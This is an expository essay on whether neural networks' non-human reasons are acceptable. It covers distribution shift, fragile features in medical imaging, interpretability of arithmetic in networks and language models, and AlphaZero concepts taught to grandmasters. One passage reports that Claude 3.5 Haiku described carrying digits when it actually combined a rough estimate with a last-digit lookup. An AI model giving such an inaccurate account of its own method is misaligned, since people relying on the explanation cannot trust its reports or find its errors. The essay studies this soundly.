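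The probability of a feature given the label can stay the same across environments while the probability of the label given the feature changes. Suppose tumours produce a certain shadow on the X-rays of 90% of patients who have them, and 10% of patients without a tumour have a similar shadow. In a specialist clinic where half of the patients have tumours, 90% of those with the shadow have a tumour. In a screening programme where one person in a hundred has a tumour, about 8% of those with the shadow do. Tumours produce shadows in the same way in both places, but the shadow fails the condition of invariant risk minimization, which requires the probability of the label given the feature to stay the same.

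One could instead require that the probability of the feature given the label stay the same. The shadow would then meet the standard, and a doctor who knew how common tumours were could correct for the difference. Arjovsky and colleagues accept that methods of this kind could also solve their coloured-digit problem, but note that these methods would fail if the mixture of digits changed between environments. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) gives an example in which a representation has the same distribution for each label in both training environments and classifies the training inputs perfectly, but still fails in a third environment. It fails because the distribution of the stable feature changes between environments, even among inputs with the same label.

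One cannot tell from a picture which of these structures produced it. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) treats colour in the original coloured digits as an effect of the label, and adds a version with similar-looking digits in which colour and label both depend on the same random noise.

If the label is whatever annotators say, only features they respond to can cause it. Shifting the pixels by two brightness steps would hardly ever change an annotator's answer, but covering a horse's head and legs might. Requiring features to cause the label would therefore select the features people use over fragile ones, simply because people produced the labels. If the label instead records which animal was in front of the camera, neither ears nor fragile patterns cause it, and we can distinguish them only by how stable their links to the label are.

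### Fragile features under corruption

An attack on a classifier is also a distribution shift, in which someone makes the worst permitted change to every picture. If the standard includes such environments, every fragile feature fails it by definition. Whether it should include them depends on how the classifier is used. People try to get abusive messages past a filter, but nobody may ever attack a network that classifies tissue slides inside a hospital laboratory. For the laboratory, the question is whether fragile features stay predictive under changes that nobody designed to defeat them.

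The most direct evidence comes from a study of medical images that Mouton and colleagues published in April 2026. They used five collections, including tissue slides, retinal scans and chest X-rays, with the images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. For each collection, they trained one network normally, one adversarially and one on images that looked mislabelled, in which only fragile features were meant to predict the label. Adversarial changes could shift each pixel value by at most 4 of 255 brightness steps. They measured *balanced accuracy*, which averages the accuracy for each category so that common categories do not dominate.

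On ordinary test images, the networks trained on mislabelled images reached 59.24% accuracy on the tissue slides (guessing gives 11%) and 81.62% on the chest X-rays for pneumonia (guessing gives 50%). Mouton and colleagues assigned the labels at random, so faint traces of robust features may account for some of this accuracy, as they did in CIFAR-10.

They then tested all the networks on corrupted versions of the test images, with added noise, blur, changed contrast or heavy file compression. The tissue slides and retinal scans show the largest effects that they describe in detail:

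| Images | Training | Unaltered | Corrupted | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% | about 0% |
| Tissue slides | Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% | 57.45% |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% | about 0% |
| Retinal scans | Adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% | 59.00% |

Across the five collections, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2 to 12 percentage points, but on most of them it raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points. The accuracy of networks trained only on fragile features fell to slightly above chance when the images were corrupted. Mouton and colleagues conclude that fragile features help while conditions stay the same and do harm when conditions change, and that the choice between the two kinds of network should depend on where people will use the network.

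Pneumonia was the exception. Adversarial training did not give the best result on corrupted X-rays, and the network trained only on fragile features still did well on them. On unaltered X-rays, that network came within about two points of the adversarially trained one, which scored 83.68%. So a feature that an adversary can reverse with a tiny change may still be predictive under blur and noise, even though fragile features were more likely to be unstable in these experiments.

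The corruption tests also provide little evidence about how a model would perform at another hospital. Noise and blur act directly on fine detail, so they resemble the changes that adversarial training guards against. At another hospital, the fine detail might stay the same while the patients, the dyes or the way technicians position the slide differ. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that they used only artificial corruptions and that images from independent sources would be a useful test. They add that training on corrupted images might narrow the gap, and that larger images still need testing.

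### Robust features that are spurious

Adversarial training could make a network worse in new environments if the features that survive an attack are spurious. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that this happens with backgrounds. For example, the grass behind a cow covers much of the picture, and changing the brightness of its pixels by a few steps can't make it look like sand. The grass is therefore a robust feature, but it doesn't help a network recognize a cow on a beach.

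A simplified calculation shows why training against attacks favours such features. Suppose a classifier adds up two features with weights θ₁ and θ₂, and the attacker has a budget ε for the square root of the summed squared changes. The attacker can then shift the total by

ε · √(θ₁² + θ₂²)

Suppose the first feature is the shape of the animal, the second is the background, and the two nearly always agree in the training data. With all the weight on shape (1 and 0), the attacker can shift the total by ε. With equal weights (0.5 and 0.5), the total on ordinary pictures is nearly the same, but the attacker can shift it by only 0.71ε, because the attacker has to spread the budget over both features.

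If the limit applies to each feature separately, as in the panda example, an attacker can shift the total by at most ε · (|θ₁| + |θ₂|). This equals ε for both choices of weights, so the background brings no advantage unless its values are larger. A background feature with values ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight, so an attacker can shift the total by only a tenth as much. Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in their analysis of linear models.

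They then compared twenty adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. Ten had trained against attacks with a limit on the total change to an image, and ten against attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel. One test used images that other researchers had made by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, either from the same category or from a random one. Random backgrounds reduced accuracy more than they did in ordinary networks for nine of the ten networks with a total limit and five of the ten with a pixel limit. For one network design, the relative loss was 18.9% after adversarial training with the largest total limit and 9.7% after ordinary training. Another test showed land birds and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds. The accuracy gap between the two kinds of background was larger than in ordinary networks for all ten networks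 with a total limit and six of the ten with a pixel limit.

When Moayeri and colleagues tested networks on pictures with added noise or blur, the adversarially trained networks kept about the same share of their accuracy as ordinary ones. On photographs of household objects at odd angles and in unusual places, the adversarially trained networks kept a smaller share than ordinary ones. Noise and blur leave the background in place, so testing with them cannot show that a network depends on it. The same may be true of the corrupted tissue slides. The adversarially trained networks of Mouton and colleagues might rely on something as visible and as local as the token in the chest X-rays of Zech and colleagues, and tests with blurred slides would not show it. However, Mouton and colleagues trained with a pixel limit, for which the effect on backgrounds was weaker.

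Moayeri and colleagues also gave the photographs in CIFAR-10 a slight tint, usually red for five categories and green for the other five. The more reliably the tint matched the category, the better the networks withstood attacks on test pictures with the same tints. A spurious feature can therefore help a network resist attacks while making it prone to errors when that feature no longer matches the category.

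### Who chooses the environments

People decide which hospitals, cameras or countries to compare, and how large a change an adversary may make. Using stability as the standard may therefore only move the human standard from the features to these choices.

The choice of environments affects which features count as stable. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) divided a set of coloured digits into environments in two ways. The first division had four environments, and each label had a single fixed colour within each one. The second had two environments, which contained the same colours in the proportions 60 to 40 and 40 to 60. Invariant risk minimization did no better than ordinary training with either division, although a network given only grey digits solved the task perfectly.

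A bad division can also make a stable feature look unstable. Suppose someone splits the patients of the first clinic into those with X₂ near 2 and those with X₂ near −2. The best prediction of Y from X₁ is 1 + X₁/2 in one group and −1 + X₁/2 in the other. The link between X₁ and Y appears to differ between the groups, although all the patients came from the same clinic. Peters and colleagues therefore allow splits only by variables that Y does not affect, such as something that happened earlier. Random splits are harmless but don't help, because both halves have the same distribution. Merging environments is also allowed and gives each test more data, but it can hide the differences that would have revealed an unstable feature.

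These rules, which refer to how the data arose, exclude some choices of environments as mistakes, whoever makes them, but leave many others open. Arjovsky and colleagues try to avoid choosing by requiring stability in every environment that preserves how the label depends on its causes, including imaginary ones in which the sun has gone out. In their theory, only a prediction from the direct causes of the label meets this requirement. If the label records which animal was there, a photograph contains none of those causes. Even ears fail, because someone could fit every cow with a false pair. Since no feature of the photograph can meet the standard, it does not separate good features from bad ones, and a usable version has to name a narrower range of environments.

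The range of environments in which a feature must stay predictive depends on what people want the model for, but this does not require the feature to resemble human reasons. If a hospital group decides that its network must work in its own twelve hospitals, a fragile pattern in the tissue slides could pass the test while a feature that pathologists use fails. The limit on how much an adversary can change an input also depends on the model's purpose when it reflects what an attacker could really do. It comes closer to a human standard when researchers base it on what people fail to notice, because observers with sharper eyesight would set a different limit.

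People's perception might still limit the tests, because people tend to compare conditions that differ in ways they know about. A fragile pattern may depend on something nobody recorded, such as the version of the software that compressed the images. Invariant causal prediction offers some protection, because Peters and colleagues require knowing only which data came from which environment, not what differs between the environments. If two hospitals use different software, a pattern that depends on it can fail the comparison before anyone has discovered why. If all the hospitals use the same software, the pattern will pass, and as with emeralds before time t, the comparison cannot show what would happen after an update. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* concludes more generally that, without data from the new environment, one has to assume that something stays the same.

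## Correct arithmetic by methods people do not use

A proof can cover cases that nobody has tested, so arithmetic does not need this kind of assumption. If a network adds numbers in a way that no person would, one can still check whether the method always gives the right answer. Finding out which method the network uses is harder.

### Addition on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap around after a fixed point, as hours do on a clock, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, to add modulo 113. There are 113 × 113, or 12,769, possible questions, and the network trained on 30% of them. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication of its size or digits. It soon answered all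 the training questions correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%.

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network turns numbers into angles. It represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It then combines the coordinates of a and b using two standard identities:

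cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

For 5 + 4 modulo 7, take w = 2π/7, or about 51.4°. The angle for 5 is 257.1° and the angle for 4 is 205.7°. They add up to 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°, the angle for 2. The scores are:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
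|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The method always works because a cosine equals 1 only at a whole number of turns. For modulus 113, this happens only when k(a + b − c) is a multiple of 113. Since 113 is prime and does not divide k, a + b − c must also be a multiple of 113, so c is the right answer.

With 113 candidates, however, some wrong candidate scores 0.998 whatever the value of k, very close to the right answer's score of 1. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies. A wrong candidate that scores high at one frequency usually scores low at another. If all five count equally, the right answer totals 5 and no wrong one exceeds 2.6.

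### How researchers identified the method

The proof applies to the formula, but it takes experiments to find out whether the network computes that formula. Nanda and colleagues first noticed that activity throughout the network rose and fell periodically as the input numbers increased. They then fitted a weighted sum of the five cosine scores to the network's outputs, and this sum accounted for 95% of the variation.

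They also found that removing any one of the key frequencies from the network's outputs greatly increased its error, while removing everything except the key frequencies reduced the error by 70%. Deleting the ten directions of internal activity that carry the five cosines and five sines made the network do worse than random guessing. The fitted formula therefore describes components that the network depends on, not just its outputs.

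The same tools showed how the method developed. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, accuracy hardly changed on either set of questions, but removing the key frequencies damaged the answers to the training questions more and more. The network was replacing memorised answers with calculated ones, so it came to give the same answers to those questions for a different reason.

### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

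Later work showed that networks do not always learn this method for modular addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that Zhong and colleagues found networks that average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. In the example, the average of the points for 5 and 4 lies in the direction of 4.5, which is half the sum, so the network still has to compute the full sum. Zhong and colleagues named this method "pizza" and the original one "clock", and found that one network can contain both. Other researchers had proposed extending the clock method to other operations, such as combining rearrangements of a list, but Stander and colleagues then showed that networks trained on rearrangements used a different method.

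McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks and pizzas both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. In the exact version, a number below 91 can be identified from its remainders after division by 7 and 13. If these are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be 10. Since 113 has no smaller factors, a network cannot use exact remainders. Instead, each neuron is active for answers that lie close together on one of the circles, and the network finds the answer by combining circles. If a network picks its frequencies at random, the number m that it needs satisfies

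m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

where n is the modulus, ρ is the desired chance of success, and δ is the margin over every wrong answer, as a share of the right answer's score. For a 90% chance of a margin of one tenth, six frequencies are enough for modulus 113 and thirteen for modulus 1,000,000. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies in trained networks grows in this slow, logarithmic way.

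Whether two networks use the same method therefore depends on how detailed the description is. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that a different type of network also learned the clock method, and tested this by intervening on the network's weights. None of these corrections casts doubt on the method's validity.

People add hours on a clock face in a similar way, but nobody adds 61 and 87 by comparing 113 cosines. Still, none of the four complaints that people may mean by "wrong reason" applies, because the calculation determines the right answer in every case and anyone who knows trigonometry can check it.

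### Helices in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

All three models represented a number by its position on a line and on four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a generalised helix. On the circle of period 10, numbers with the same last digit share a point. To add 36 and 59 on this circle, one adds their angles, 216° and 324°. The sum is a full turn plus 180°, which is the point for numbers ending in 5. On the circle of period 100, their angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the point for 95.

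To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, the researchers ran it on one sum, replaced its internal activity for the first number with activity from a second sum, and measured how much the score of the second sum's answer rose. At the most effective layer, the real activity raised the score by 8.34, activity rebuilt from the helix raised it by 7.21, and activity rebuilt from a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. The helix did less well for multiplication by 1.5 (5.16, compared with 7.86 for the real activity), so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

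Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock method, but they could not isolate the step that combines the angles. They accept that the method may be one of several working together. Their replacement tests used only sums that the model got right, so they cannot show why GPT-J got a fifth of the sums wrong.

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, instead describe how models represent numbers in terms of ordinary digits. The two accounts overlap, because the circle of period 10 records the last digit, and Kantamneni and Tegmark describe decimal digits as a helix with periods 10, 100 and so on. Language models also do not always use a circular method to reason about cyclic concepts. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses base-10 addition for this.

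### A rough sum and a last digit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. It found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum as "near 92", and the other uses a memorised table of one-digit sums to find that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. Together, the two paths give 95.

Two imprecise paths can together produce an exact answer. If the model picks the number with the right last digit that is nearest to its estimate, it will be right whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. If the estimate for 36 + 59 were 89 instead of 92, the model would answer 85, which is ten too low.

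The model also uses the last-digit path outside arithmetic exercises. The feature for "a 6 plus a 9" was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "a 9 plus a 9", the model predicted 1998 instead.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The trace of that conversation showed the same two paths as before. The reply was partly accurate, since the model does look up 6 + 9, but its tens digit depended on the rough estimate, not on a carried 1. They explain that the model learned to add and to explain addition by different processes. Its explanations imitate those in its training text, most of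 which people wrote about their own methods. This is one exchange about one sum, so it shows that a mismatch can occur but not how often.

### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama models and concluded that the models use no general algorithm for arithmetic. In their account, a model adds up the effects of many neurons that each follow a narrow rule. For example, when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, one neuron in Llama3-8B slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. This neuron contributes to the answer 158 for 226 − 68.

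About 200 neurons per layer in the later half of Llama3-8B were enough for nearly all its arithmetic, and an automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to a rule. Switching off all the neurons for one rule cut accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on questions that fit the rule, and by less on other questions. Questions that the model got wrong had more neurons with applicable rules on average, but those neurons gave the correct answer less support.

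Nikankin and colleagues regard the periodic features as only part of this mechanism, but some of the disagreement is about the level of description. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 picks out one point on the circle of period 10, and one that responds to a range of results picks out part of a larger circle or of the line. McCracken and colleagues describe the neurons of an exact method similarly. A collection of narrow rules can therefore amount to a general algorithm if the rules cover every case and their combined support always favours the right answer. In these language models, the combined support sometimes fails to favour the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose the types of rule themselves, so some of the 9% of neurons that matched none of those types could follow a pattern that people would not recognise.

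### Carries in longer sums

Such methods can fail on longer sums. A model that writes a sum from left to right needs each carry before it has added the columns that produce it. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) reports that models rely on looking one digit ahead, which works fairly well for two numbers but fails for more. If the digits are random, the next column alone leaves the carry undecided 10% of the time with two numbers and 20% with three. In 445 + 555, the hundreds and the tens each add up to 9, so only the last column shows that the answer begins with a 1.

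Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, examined Qwen3-4B, a small language model, as it added three ten-digit numbers. They found that it represents the carry as a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the sums of the columns to the right. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the potential for the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The correct carry is this number rounded down, or 1.

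In their account, the model's estimate of Φ is noisy, so it gets the carry wrong mostly when Φ is close to a whole number. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, the model would get the carry wrong about a third of the time when Φ is 0.98, and almost never when Φ is 0.5. A wrong carry would make the resulting digit off by one, a common error in these models. Wen and colleagues could often read the correct digit from the model's internal activity even when its output was wrong, and they used this to correct errors.

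This is good evidence about one small model, but *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still calls a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic an open problem.

### Exact, patchy and misreported methods

The modular method is non-human but exact, so the only remaining objection to it is that it is unfamiliar. A non-human method can also be unreliable, like a carry estimate that fails near whole numbers. The objection then is that it gives wrong answers to some of the sums it is used for, which is equally true of a child who follows the school method but forgets to carry. Knowing how an unreliable method works makes it less dangerous. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) reports using an analysis of one small network to predict that it would do badly on a rare kind of sum, and confirming this by experiment.

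A model can also misreport its method. This doesn't make the answer of 95 any less correct, but someone who believed the explanation would look for errors in the wrong places. The model's method can fail because of a poor estimate of the total, while carrying doesn't involve an estimate. Misreporting a method is also independent of whether the method is reliable, because a model could misdescribe an exact method or accurately describe an unreliable one.

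A patchy method and a wrong explanation of the method also take different tests to detect. Testing a model on enough difficult sums will expose a patchy method, but a model's explanation may be wrong even if it gets every sum right. To detect a wrong explanation, researchers have to compare it with the model's internal computation, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their traces for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

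## Chess and Go ideas that people learned from machines

Anyone who can add can check a network's sums, whatever method produced them, but the moves of the best chess and Go programs are harder to check because these programs beat every human player. Researchers have therefore looked inside the programs for the ideas behind the moves and tried to teach some of those ideas to strong players. If the players then find better moves in new positions, they have learned a reason for choosing moves that only the program had used before.

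The chess work uses AlphaZero, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, which learned by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and gives a probability for each possible move and a forecast of the result. A search procedure uses the network to look ahead through moves and replies to choose a move. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities match the moves the search preferred and its forecasts match how the games ended. AlphaZero starts with the rules and random network settings, and uses no human games.

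### Human concepts in a self-taught program

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tested whether AlphaZero represents the concepts that people use. They defined each concept as a function of the position. A simple one equals 1 if the player to move still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. More complicated ones, such as king safety, came from the scoring formula of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with much human knowledge written into it.

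For each concept, the researchers fitted a *linear probe*, which predicts the concept's value from a weighted sum of the network's activity at one layer. They typically fitted it on 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on others. Some concepts are easy to predict from the board alone, so the researchers also fitted probes to the raw position and to the untrained network's activity. Many concepts that were hard to predict from either became predictable after about 32,000 of the million training steps, mostly from activity in the first half of the network.

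They also tried to reproduce the network's forecast of the result from human concepts. When they used only the numbers of each kind of piece, the weights settled near the values that beginners learn, such as a queen being worth about nine pawns. Material (the total value of the pieces) and space mattered early in training, and king safety and mobility became important later. Before he saw these results, Kramnik compared games between successive versions of the program and described a similar order. He found that the earliest version misjudged material and that later ones improved mainly at judging which attacks on a king would succeed.

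This agreement is more impressive than agreement between two image classifiers, because the classifiers learn from labels that people chose. AlphaZero and human players learned the same game separately and arrived at similar values for the pieces. But a probe can find only concepts that someone tests for, and a successful probe shows only a correlation, which doesn't prove that the network uses the concept. Probes for Stockfish's measure of threats at first became more accurate during training, then less accurate as AlphaZero grew stronger. Most of the patterns that McGrath and colleagues extracted from the later layers remain unexplained.

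AlphaZero's choice of first move also developed differently from people's. It began by choosing about equally among the 20 possible first moves, then narrowed to the equivalent of about seven equally likely moves. Human first moves became more varied, from the equivalent of 1.3 choices in games recorded between 1400 and 1800 to 3.7 by the end of the twentieth century. McGrath and colleagues caution that the human records cover mostly good players, whereas AlphaZero's include its games as a beginner.

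Separate training runs also sometimes produced different preferences. In the Ruy Lopez, a much-studied opening, Black has two replies that experts now consider about equally good. Two of four training runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the other reply a probability almost as high. These are the network's probabilities before any search, but they show that a strong program can strongly favor a move for reasons unrelated to the move's quality.

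### Searching for what only the machine knows

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025; first version 2023) represent human and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles, H and M. The overlap, M ∩ H, is what both know, H − M is what only people know, and M − H is what only machines know. A probe for a known human concept can only explore the overlap. Schut and colleagues wanted to find knowledge in M − H and teach it to people.

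"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" defines a concept as a "unit of knowledge" that helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. It assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the internal activity of AlphaZero's network, so a weighted sum of the activity measures how strongly the concept is present. This may miss concepts that the network stores in a more complicated way.

To find a direction without human labels, they compare a line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with one that it rejected. Let z⁺ₜ be the list of activities in one layer after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ the corresponding list for the rejected line. They look for the list of weights v that minimises

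‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Read literally, a list of zeros would satisfy these conditions, so a working version needs some margin between the two sides.

Suppose the layer has only three numbers, (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) in the chosen line and (0.3, 0.2, 0.6) in the rejected one, and the chosen line has to score at least 1 higher. A weight of 1.67 on the first number is enough. The second number can't help because it is the same in both lines, and using the third alone would take a weight of −10. The total size of the weights is therefore smallest when only the first number is used. In a real layer with thousands of numbers, minimizing this total leaves most weights at zero, which is why the researchers call the result *sparse*.

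The researchers can reverse the inequality to find things that the chosen line avoids, such as losing a piece. They leave out pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them may be arbitrary. Once they have a direction, they look for other positions in which it separates the chosen line from a rejected one. They use these positions as puzzles that illustrate the concept, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

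Many of the directions found this way represent familiar ideas or apply to a single position. To favour advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo rating scale, which means the stronger one should score about 61% of the points available in games between them.

They then tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's puzzles. They trained it to copy the final version's move probabilities on some of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much more slowly. After 50 passes through a small set of the concept's puzzles, the student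 did as well on that concept as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

A student trained on a concept's puzzles also improved more on random positions than a student trained on random positions did. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the puzzles being good training material in general, rather than from one idea they share.

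The other filter tests novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network, and counted how many independent directions the activity covered. In one late layer, the human games covered 7,857 directions and AlphaZero's 8,269. They then tried to rebuild each concept's weights v from k directions of each kind:

novelty = (error using k directions from human games) − (error using k directions from AlphaZero's games)

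A concept passed only if this difference was positive for every k tested. The filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teaching test, and 17 or 18 of those would also pass the filter.

This measures what people have played, which may differ from what they know. A grandmaster may understand a plan and reject it, or may rarely get to use it because opponents avoid the positions where it works. All the measurements also come from AlphaZero's own network, which may respond in more varied ways to AlphaZero's games because it learned from games like them. Schut and colleagues did check that the difference was not already present in the raw positions, where AlphaZero's games covered 728 directions and human games covered 730.

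### A queen retreat and a queen sacrifice

Chess players name each square by its column, a to h from White's left, and its row, 1 to 8 from White's side. In one of the puzzles, Black's king is on f8 with weakened defences, and White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack it. The aim is to trap the king, so most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to c1, on White's back row.

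The plan is to regroup White's pieces on the left half of the board, far from the black king. This reduces the pressure on the king and gives Black many moves to improve the defence. Both are normally good reasons to reject a plan, but according to Schut and colleagues, this is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any short label oversimplifies it.

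In another puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then moves the bishop to e3. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king more exposed, so White can give up the queen (nine points on the usual scale) for a bishop and a knight (six together) and still have the better position. If the pawn were still on h7, the same sacrifice would lose. Players usually sacrifice a queen for an immediate gain, but here White continues to develop pieces.

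People already know the ideas in these plans, such as provoking weaknesses, giving up material and switching sides. Schut and colleagues suggest that people have fixed expectations about which ideas matter in which positions, and that AlphaZero has formed its own. For example, it gives less weight to material. If so, people mostly lack AlphaZero's new connections between familiar concepts. Anyone can see a queen on c1, so these features are more like the texture that people notice but do not use to name an object than the faint patterns that they cannot see.

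### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested whether four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title, could learn the concepts. In the first phase, the players solved puzzles without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play. In the third, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase, and each had a different set.

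| Grandmaster | Correct before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Correct on new puzzles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(The published table gives the last score as 7 of 15, but the reported gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16.) Together, the players went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

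Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. The standard error looks too small. With those rises and falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles, it should be at least 0.3. The average would still be above zero by a fair margin with a standard error near 0.3, but a simpler test gives weaker evidence of a gain. If a player's score on a concept, when it changed, were equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight out of ten would rise by chance about 5.5% of the time.

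The study also had no comparison group. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might simply start looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players at this level look for unobvious moves anyway. They may be right, but it is hard to know how much of a jump from none right to five came from looking for stranger moves. When the researchers taught networks, they controlled for general improvement by training the same student network on random positions. They could have done the same for people by showing some grandmasters solutions from unrelated concepts.

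The study counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. A player who found a different move of equal strength would have scored nothing, and the opposite preferences in the Ruy Lopez show that such ties occur. Leaving out lines with similar ratings makes ties less likely, but it does not remove positions that AlphaZero misjudges. The players also did not play games afterwards that might show whether they had become stronger.

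The study also used only concepts that had passed two filters, and it taught them to some of the best players alive, so it cannot show how much of what AlphaZero has learned people could learn. People may be unable to learn some concepts that the student network learned quickly, and may easily learn others that it failed to learn.

Even so, the study shows more than people copying a machine, because the test positions were new and remembering AlphaZero's moves was not enough to solve them. One player also explained that a queen move in one of the puzzles kept out an enemy knight, protected a pawn and prepared for a later advance, which the player called "not natural". Like the ophthalmologists who learned to read sex from retinal photographs, the grandmasters probably learned something real, but how much is very uncertain with only four people and about a hundred answers.

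### Move 37 and professional Go

The best-known machine idea of this kind comes from Go, in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Players usually made such moves on the third or fourth line, because a stone on the fifth lets the opponent take secure territory between it and the edge.

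The move surprised both Lee and the commentators. Schut and colleagues use it as their main example of knowledge in M − H, although AlphaGo, unlike AlphaZero, had first trained on human games. In some ways the move was soon within people's reach, since they could discuss it and try it themselves. It is harder to establish whether they also understood it.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) looks for a wider effect in more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used a superhuman Go program to compare the estimated chance of winning after each professional's move with the chance after the program's own choice. If the estimates are 49% for the professional's move and 52% for the program's, the professional's decision was three percentage points worse. The comparison took 58 billion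 simulated game patterns, or about 10,000 per move.

Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also more often played moves that were not in earlier records, and these moves became associated with better decisions. The researchers suggest that the programs may have led players to leave traditional strategies and explore new ones.

Imitation could produce much of the same pattern. A professional who memorises an opening that a program often plays will get a higher score for quality without knowing why the moves are good. The first professional to try one of the program's unusual moves will also be credited with a novel decision. Moves played after a game has left any sequence the players could have prepared test understanding better, because memory helps little there. The grandmasters' new puzzles tested chess players in roughly this way.

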